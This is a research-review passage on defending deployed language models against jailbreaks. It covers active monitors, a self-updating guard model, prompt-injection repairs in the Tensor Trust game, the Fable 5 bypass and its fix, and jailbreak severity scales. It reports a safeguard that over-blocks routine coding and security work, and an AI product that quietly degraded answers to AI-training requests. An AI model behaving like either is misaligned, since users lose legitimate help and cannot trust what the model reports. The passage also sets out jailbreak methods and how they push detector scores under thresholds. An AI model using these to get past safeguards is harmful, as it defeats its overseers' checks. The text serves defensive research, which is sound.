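The second remedy in *JailbreaksOverTime*, active monitoring, looks for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests, whatever the prompts look like. It starts with prompts whose answers a moderation tool has flagged as harmful. GPT-4o-mini then separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, which it did correctly 95% of the time in a test. The monitor replaces that request with each of ten known harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

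For the homework assistant, the monitor might take the request for a play and replace the pupil's equation with a history essay, a chemistry problem and eight tasks from other subjects. If the assistant completes at least five of them, the play counts as a jailbreak. The tasks have to come from different subjects because the assistant may ignore the new task and solve the old equation again, and ten solutions to that equation would count as only one subject.

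At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. It was much better than the self-trained detector at catching attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that were absent from the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. The detector's recall of 99.8% therefore applies to jailbreaks that people wrote and shared in 2023, and is little evidence of how well it catches other types.

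The monitor is too slow and expensive to check every prompt. About 6% of the WildChat prompts produced an answer that the moderation tool flagged. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have to run ten test prompts for each of about 60,000 requests. With a model that has better safety training than Mistral, fewer prompts would probably need checking. The monitor also can't run until the model has answered, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts, who could add confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training data. When they instead let the monitor automatically check every prompt the detector had passed, recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. On a million benign requests, this would add 1,000 false alarms.

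Every version of the detector was tested on the same prompts, so the difference in recall can be attributed to retraining. The study cannot show how attackers would have reacted to being blocked. The researchers chose the weekly schedule, so it isn't a measured response time.

### A guard model that updates itself in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a guard from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's customers use the guard to screen requests to their AI systems and the systems' answers. It is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that works in Chinese and English. The attackers are people who send harmful requests to these systems, but the paper includes little else about them. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor found 15 new threats that its guard did not handle, and the paper gives detailed results for six.

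Staff decide when to start a round of updates, so the guard's updating is only partly automatic. For a new jailbreak technique, they gather attacks from customer reports, internal tests, research papers and forums, then write a description of the technique and supply at least 30 examples. New kinds of harmful content are harder to notice because the requests look ordinary. Sangfor often learns of them from customers, for instance when a bank reports that the guard is letting gambling requests through.

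The system also searches live traffic for unfamiliar content. It converts each conversation into an embedding and calculates its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations whose distance is above the 99th percentile of the same measure for the training examples, then groups similar ones together. Once a group has 30 members, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask, or noise. A rare but serious kind of misuse might take a long time to reach 30 conversations.

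After staff confirm the threat, three AI agents carry out the update:

- **Generation.** The first agent writes about 4,000 harmful and benign examples. For a jailbreak technique, it works out how the technique rewrites a request and applies the same changes to requests from Sangfor's own collection. For a new kind of harm, it imitates the confirmed examples and adds harmless requests on the same subject.
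- **Validation.** The second agent checks the labels and the variety of the examples, then runs the current guard on each one eight times. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones.
- **Training and routing.** The third agent trains a new guard on the examples kept from all rounds so far, tests it, and decides whether to release it.

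The validation agent keeps more easy examples of the class, harmful or benign, that the guard already handles better. Most of the difficult examples belong to the other class, so the extra easy ones prevent the new guard from overcorrecting. In the gambling round, reversing the proportions raised the false positive rate on the test set from 1.5% to 8.0%.

A new version qualifies for release if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, the first agent generates new data. Otherwise, the guard gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which gives the most weight to examples the guard still gets wrong. If a round fails twice, staff take over.

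The 5-point limit applies to each round separately, so the guard could lose 25 points on an old threat over five rounds without breaking the rule. Its actual losses were far smaller.

### Results on new and old threats

The table shows F1 scores before and after the round that addressed each threat, and again for the sixth and last update.

| Threat, in order of update | Type | Before its round | After its round | After the sixth round |
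|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | Jailbreak | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | Harm category | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Dangerous safety advice | Harm category | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | Harm category | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | Jailbreak | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | Jailbreak | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

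By the last update, the guard had lost at most 0.6 points on any threat since the round that addressed it. Training each version on the examples from all previous rounds probably helped prevent larger losses. Scores on six general safety benchmarks also held up, although one, OpenAI's moderation set, fell by 4 points in the gambling round before mostly recovering. The release rule does not cover these benchmarks.

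The guard sometimes improved on known threats while getting worse on an unfamiliar one. In the role-play round, the reinforcement learning stage raised the guard's score on every threat it had already trained on, but lowered its score on requests disguised as mathematics, which it had not yet trained on, from 73.2% to 68.7%.

F1 scores also don't show whether an update reduces missed requests or false alarms. The original guard caught only 43% of the gambling requests in the test, and the update for that threat raised recall to 99%. For role-play, the original guard already caught 97% of the harmful requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. The role-play update cut these false alarms to 1.7% and left recall almost unchanged.

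The test sets came mainly from live traffic and included requests the guard had misclassified, so the scores before each round are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of similar requests. Some sets were small, such as the one for dangerous safety advice, which has 128 harmful and 56 harmless examples. As a more independent check, Sangfor tested the final guard on attacks from three published jailbreak methods that resemble the techniques in the table. These sets contain no benign prompts, so recall can be calculated from their F1 scores. The guard caught about 89% of the classical Chinese attacks, 94% of the role-play attacks and 86% of the attacks based on formal logic.

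Sangfor also tested AdaptiveGuard, which starts an update when an input looks unlike its training data. The territorial claims and the dangerous safety advice never triggered an update, and its F1 scores on them stayed at 18.8% and 70.1%. Both consist of ordinary-looking statements, so a system that updates only on strange wording doesn't learn from them.

### How long a round took

A typical round took 16 hours. Staff spent about 2 hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples, the agents took 5 hours to generate data and 3 to check it, and training took 6 hours on eight processors. Reinforcement learning added another 8 hours in two of the six rounds. Sangfor's previous manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat, so the new one was roughly two to six times as fast.

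The system handled 14 of the 15 threats in about two months, whereas staff had previously handled at most three or four a month. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. Staff then took over.

The timing of the improvements is fairly good evidence that the updates caused them. The guard's score on gambling stayed between 52% and 60% through the first three rounds, then rose to 98.6% in the round that addressed gambling. A general improvement in the guard would not explain a sudden rise on one threat. But the test sets were fixed, so the study cannot show whether attackers found ways around the new versions or whether successful misuse became less common.

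The 16-hour figure is a better guide to how long the technical work takes at a large AI company than to its full response time. The count starts only when staff confirm a threat, so it leaves out the time taken to discover it. Staff confirmation takes little of the total time, and Sangfor keeps this step because it makes the training data harder to corrupt. Sangfor also notes that release reviews now partly determine its pace. Sangfor's guard handles only single requests or single exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation.

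### Repairs in a prompt-injection game

Neither study measured how well attackers did when they returned after a repair. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this with records from Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo, and wrote instructions telling the model to grant access only to someone with the right code. Other players tried to steal money by sending text that would make the model reply "access granted". The defences were instructions rather than detectors, and a player could both defend and attack.

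The game recorded 415,644 attacks on other players between June 2023 and February 2024, of which 7.9% succeeded. Defenders could read every attack against them and the model's reply. Chen and colleagues grouped attacks with similar wording into families and looked at what happened after the 12,531 occasions when a family first broke through a player's defence.

Many accounts were barely used, and owners returned within a week of only 27% of breaches. When they returned, they changed their defence within an hour in 32% of cases and within a week in 78%. Among breaches that led to a change within a week, the median delay was 2.9 hours. Owners rewrote the instructions in 91% of the changes and switched to a different model in most of the rest.

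After a defender made a change, the success rate of attacks from the family that had caused the breach fell from 52% to 22%. Against other defenders, the success rate of the same families went from 25% to 26%. If the attacks had become less effective in general, for instance because of an update to the language model, their success rate against other defenders should have fallen too.

### Separating the repair from other causes

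Chen and colleagues used the other defenders as a comparison group. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the defenders who made a repair:

(22% − 52%) − (26% − 25%) = −31 percentage points.

This simple calculation is unreliable because the figures before and after the repairs come from partly different breaches. The 52% is based on 913 attacks and the 22% on 9,907. If the breaches with many attacks after the repair involved stronger defenders, the success rate would fall even if the repairs did nothing.

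The main estimate therefore uses only the 203 breaches in which attacks from the family targeted both the repaired account and other accounts, before and after the change. For each breach, Chen and colleagues calculated how much more attack success fell against the repaired account than against the others. The average difference was 24.5 points, with a 95% interval of 13.3 to 36.2 points. These breaches are atypical because they involved more widely used attacks and had a median delay before the repair of 16.8 hours instead of 2.9. Five attack families account for 45% of the weight in the average, but leaving out any one of them changes the estimate by at most about 5 points.

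The repairs worked better against close copies of the original attack. The difference was 47.4 points when Chen and colleagues counted only attacks with exactly the same text, and 16.5 points when they defined a family more broadly than in the main analysis. Each definition covers a somewhat different set of breaches, but the pattern suggests that many players repaired their defence against the wording they had seen more than against the technique behind it.

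There is little evidence that the attacks would have become less successful without repairs, as they might have if some breaches were lucky. After breaches that led to no change, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time. But players chose when to make repairs, and attackers chose whether to return. If the most skilled attackers moved to easier accounts after a repair, the success rate would fall by more than the repair itself caused. Only an experiment that assigned repairs at random could rule this out.

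The median delay of 2.9 hours does not apply to a large AI product. In the game, a player working alone could rewrite a few sentences, and the only check was that the model still accepted the correct access code, which is like testing a new detector on a single benign request. The median also excludes owners who never returned or took longer than a week.

How quickly attackers copied successful attacks may be more relevant. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but never reached them. Most of this reuse happened within a day, and nearly all of it was by players who had already been attacking others, so the attack history rarely led newcomers to start attacking.

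This creates a problem for developers who share details of a new jailbreak so that others can repair their defences. Chen and colleagues propose testing whether a description of the technique would be enough without the full text of the attack. Sharing only a description might slow repairs, however, because defenders also use the text to test their changes. When owners returned after a breach, they tried an attack from the same family on their own defence within a week in 42% of cases.

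## Case reports of jailbreak fixes in deployed products

A player in the Tensor Trust game could repair a defence alone by rewriting a few sentences. Repairing a commercial model may involve the developer, the researchers who found the jailbreak, government testers and millions of customers. Most published accounts of such repairs come from the developers, and none includes a comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how well a fix worked. They are more useful for learning what delays a fix and whom it burdens.

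### The Fable 5 case

The best-documented case concerns Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced off the market three days after its release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
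| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new detector |
| July 1 | Users regain access to Fable 5 |

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards on finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 without details of the security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

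The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. The head of a security company who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

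If Anthropic was right, the bypass gave an attacker only what a weaker model would have provided openly, but if the administration was right, it removed the main difference between the public model and the restricted one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested on June 26, two weeks after the order.

### What the new detector did

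Anthropic trained a new detector to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the detector flags a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic claims that the detector blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through may contain some information but too little detail to help an attacker. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, gives the figure as 99.9%.

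Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of attempts behind the claim. By the calculation used earlier for benign sessions, a tester would need at least 299 independent attempts, all blocked, to be 95% confident that the detector stops more than 99% of attempts. The tester would need more if any got through.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. When Anthropic announced that its product was returning to the market, it wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own summary of CAISI's view. Because the praise covers both the old and new safeguards, it gives little idea of how much the new detector improved them.

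Anthropic acknowledged that the new detector flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase. Readers therefore cannot calculate how many harmless requests the detector blocked for each attack it stopped, as in the 30-day comparison.

### How a safety margin works

The detector's false alarms added to those that Anthropic had planned for. At launch, Anthropic had set Fable 5's detectors to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any of its previous models.

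Suppose a detector scores requests from 0 to 100, and truly harmful ones score at least 70. A threshold of 70 would leave no margin. With a threshold of 50, the detector would also block requests that score from 50 to 69, most of which are harmless.

Now suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of any request by 15 points. Without a margin, a harmful request that scored 75 drops to 60 and gets through. With the threshold at 50, the detector still blocks it. The jailbreak now works only on requests that originally scored between 50 and 64, all of them inside the margin. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 30 points would drop the harmful request to 45 and get it through despite the margin. A threshold of 30 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scored between 30 and 49.

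Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only reaches answers inside the margin or just beyond it, narrow harmful if it unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a wide range of them. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

A wider margin also makes more things count as jailbreaks. If a detector blocks a harmless request and someone rewords it to get an answer, that person has bypassed the safeguard, even though the answer itself is acceptable. A developer that widens its margin should therefore expect more reports of successful jailbreaks, and the number of reports alone does not show whether the product has become less safe.

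In a July 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says the margin includes many requests to look for weaknesses that other models or tools can already find, and to scan publicly accessible systems. The detectors should allow most core defensive work, such as debugging, installing security updates and analysing malicious software, but they sometimes block this too. Anthropic wants to block riskier work, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, even though security professionals do it legitimately every day. A detector cannot easily tell from a request whether the user has permission, so Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give only known users access.

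### Complaints about false alarms

Users had objected to Fable 5's safeguards before the new detector existed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a dispute in the first days after launch over how Anthropic handled requests for help with training advanced AI models. Anthropic had been lowering the quality of the answers without telling users. After a backlash, it began openly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. The change also helps with detecting errors, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

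Independent testers had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. This shows how much a detector's false alarms can vary between kinds of work, though ordinary programmers did not necessarily face the same rate.

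Johnson reported that security professionals had complained publicly that the safeguards blocked routine defensive tasks, and expected the new restrictions to make such work even harder. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These reports confirm that false alarms had a commercial cost, but they cannot be used to estimate how often false alarms occurred, because people who had no problems would have had little reason to speak up.

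### Later reductions

Anthropic first reduced false alarms in biology. On August 7, it replaced the broad biology detector used at launch. It reported that in its own tests, the change cut the number of biology requests passed from Fable 5 to a less capable model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still passed on, so the new detector helped patients and students more than professional researchers.

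Anthropic changed the cybersecurity detectors on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that, according to Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, fell 60% compared with the previous Fable 5 safeguards. If "previous" means the June 30 detector, interventions would now be below their launch level, unless the June fix had raised them by more than 150%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, its report on the model's testing, also states that false positives are lower than at Fable 5's launch.

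The 60% figure counts all interventions, including correct ones, so it is not a reduction in the false positive rate. Part of the drop may come from a rule change. Fable 5.1 allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and a detector will intervene less often if its developer narrows what it should block. Some requests that would have needed a bypass in June may therefore be allowed now.

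Fable 5.1 still has a wide safety margin. Anthropic kept it because the new model is more capable at cyberattacks and because the detectors still need improvement. These detectors trigger more often than those of Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. Anthropic recommends that security professionals apply for verified access to a less restricted model for tasks that both attackers and defenders might want help with.

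The *System Card* also describes how Anthropic trains the detectors on new attacks. Anthropic starts with a collection of forbidden exchanges and modifies them to resemble the types of jailbreak that concern it most. Automated attackers then look for prompts that get through, and Anthropic adds these to the training data over several rounds. It gives extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these could enable large-scale misuse. The finished detectors work in two stages, like the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

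### What the 18 days measure

The controls ended 18 days after the export order, but the response time should be measured from when someone discovered the bypass. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its earlier statement gives that date. Accounts also seem to differ on what the company knew before the order. CNAS writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and believed there had been a misunderstanding.

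It is also unclear when the new detector was ready, and it could have been finished long before the controls ended. During the 18 days, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, CAISI tested the safeguards, and the company negotiated other commitments. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that refers to several steps Anthropic had taken or agreed to. Anthropic's announcement lists steps including earlier government access to new models and dedicated staff for joint research.

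Earlier figures make this plausible. In 2025, Anthropic could build and evaluate a detector in under three hours, and a typical round at Sangfor took 16 hours. These figures are for other detectors and can't replace the missing dates for Fable 5, but they make it unlikely that training took most of the 18 days.

The first response to the bypass was to withdraw the model, which took effect within hours of the order. This stopped every attack on Fable 5, but it also stopped all legitimate use, by what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. A detector with 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate would have had the same effect. Most developers would avoid such a measure for a minor jailbreak, though it might be justified for one that gave many people the means to cause a disaster.

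Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so the case also provides no evidence about variants of the bypass. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the best defence left 16 times as much attack success on altered strategies as on the original ones. If the new detector lost as much of its effect, a 1% miss rate on the original technique would become 16% on altered versions. The real loss could be smaller or larger, depending on how Anthropic trained the detector and how attackers changed the technique.

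### Fixes after government testing in 2025

Anthropic had already repaired its detectors several times after outside testers defeated them. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, September 12, 2025) describes how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the detectors trained on synthetic examples, over the previous year. They tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses before and after release.

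Some of these weaknesses led to narrow repairs. In one case, testers used prompt injections to get attacks past early versions of the detectors, and Anthropic patched the flaws they had exploited. In another, testers encoded harmful requests, and Anthropic improved the detectors to recognize disguised content. Anthropic claims that the detectors now recognize such content regardless of the encoding method, but gives no figures for methods that were absent from the tests.

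A universal jailbreak found by the testers led Anthropic to make a much larger change, a redesign of the safeguards. The jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges in a way the detectors could not recognize, and Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would leave the underlying weakness in place. The redesign may have been the switch to an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together and addresses attacks of a similar type. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, Anthropic chose to close a whole region of attacks instead of repairing one. This takes longer, and Anthropic's response plan allows weeks or months for attacks that exploit a fundamental weakness.

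The testers had much better access than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them unprotected versions of its models, descriptions of the safeguards and the detectors' scores, and spoke with them every day during critical phases. They could therefore develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger defences. This access probably exposed more flaws than outsiders would have found in the same time, but it also means the number of flaws found does not measure how often real attackers were succeeding.

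The table compares these repairs with the one for Fable 5.

| Repair | Time taken | Who checked it | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections and encoded requests, 2025 | Not published | No specific retest reported, though CAISI and UK AISI received later versions | None reported |
| Redesign after a universal jailbreak, 2025 | Not published | No specific retest reported, though CAISI and UK AISI received later versions | None reported |
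| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | At most 18 days from the export order | Anthropic and, by Anthropic's account, CAISI | More benign coding requests flagged, by an unpublished amount |

No side effects were reported in 2025, but there may have been some. In an Anthropic experiment that year, for instance, an updated biology detector raised false alarms on graduate-level questions.

Skilled testers can find a new jailbreak faster than a developer can usually release a repair. CNAS reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. CNAS also reports that UK AISI found a Fable 5 jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS does not call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, so its report may be consistent with Anthropic's claim that no tester had found a universal one. The table omits both cases because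 CNAS does not describe how either was repaired.

Verification of fixes may improve, because Anthropic has promised, as part of its agreement with the government, to quickly report significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. Anthropic also requires customers to let it store their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It admits that this requirement has reduced customers' goodwill, and in September it introduced safeguards for business customers that it says offer privacy equivalent to storing no data.

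### A test by outsiders after the fix

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and three other models, and published the results four weeks after Fable 5 returned. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. They ran these against each model in five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

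| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

These results come from outside Anthropic and support its claim that Fable 5 is unusually difficult to jailbreak, but they do not test the June fix. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, and an attack that works on half of the requests in an area would not count as one. Anthropic described the bypass in Amazon's report as narrow. The comparison also has no results for Fable 5 before the fix, so it cannot show whether the new detector made a difference.

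The search used only public techniques, which a developer can include in its training data. FAR.AI describes passing as a minimum standard, not proof that a model is secure. The search cost over $14,200 and did not succeed, so the true cost of finding a jailbreak could be slightly or many times higher. An attacker with a new technique might also find one for less.

### Deciding which jailbreaks need a hurried fix

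Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A developer that receives many reports must decide which ones justify a rushed detector and its false alarms. Severity ratings are meant to help with this decision. They resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

Anthropic proposed its four criteria in its June 30, 2026, announcement and published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its July post. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

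The scorer first rates capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the points for all four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level. Staff can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but cannot lower it.

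Anthropic illustrates the changing baseline with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one used to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin releasing preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Preliminary safeguards are likely to raise many false alarms, but these matter less while an attack is causing that much damage.

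The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, has since released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores four similar criteria from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the first version until then. In June, CNAS had proposed a different set of criteria for the government to use.

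| Question | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can an attacker do that was not possible before? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | – |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
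| Does it work in long conversations and agents' tasks? | – | – | Depth |

CNAS's depth criterion would distinguish a jailbreak that obtains a single answer from one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long attack. None of the criteria covers the false alarms a fix would cause. Two jailbreaks with the same rating could therefore need different responses if a detector can easily isolate one but can block the other only by also blocking a lot of ordinary work.

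### An invented example

Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that gets a coding assistant to write attacks on home internet routers. The attacks are better than those from public tools but worse than what the assistant could write without safeguards. The jailbreak works for several types of router but not for any other task. A novice can use it just by pasting it into the assistant, but finding it took the researcher a week of testing.

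On the Forum's scale, ease of deployment would be 3, the highest score, because a novice can use the jailbreak with little effort. Capability gain seems to merit a 2, since a 3 would require results similar to an unprotected model's. The scale's definitions suggest a 1 for scope, where 0 means a single target or action and 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Ease of discovery might also be 1, since finding the jailbreak took time but no special access or large sums of money. The scores of 1 and 2 are matters of judgement.

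| Situation | Capability gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports it privately | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Someone posts it on a public forum | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A free model can write the same attacks | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Not a concern for this scale |

While the jailbreak is private, the developer could reasonably spend two weeks building a careful detector that still lets people ask for help with their own routers. Once it is public, a rough detector becomes more attractive as a stopgap. If a free model later offers the same help, a hurried fix would achieve little because attackers could use that model instead. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, and that developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies.

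A scale like this cannot settle a disagreement about the facts. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 bypass had a capability gain of zero or close to it, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A score of zero would have classed the bypass as informational and given the company no reason to rush. The account in Fox Business was that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of a restricted model, which would put its capability gain near the top of the scale. Anthropic also wrote its criteria while disputing this jailbreak with the government, and a developer that scores its own product has an interest in a low result.

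CNAS suggests giving the task to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, then test them on models from several companies before judging severity. Such tests could have shown in June whether the bypass offered anything new, and could later have measured how well the fix blocked altered versions of it.
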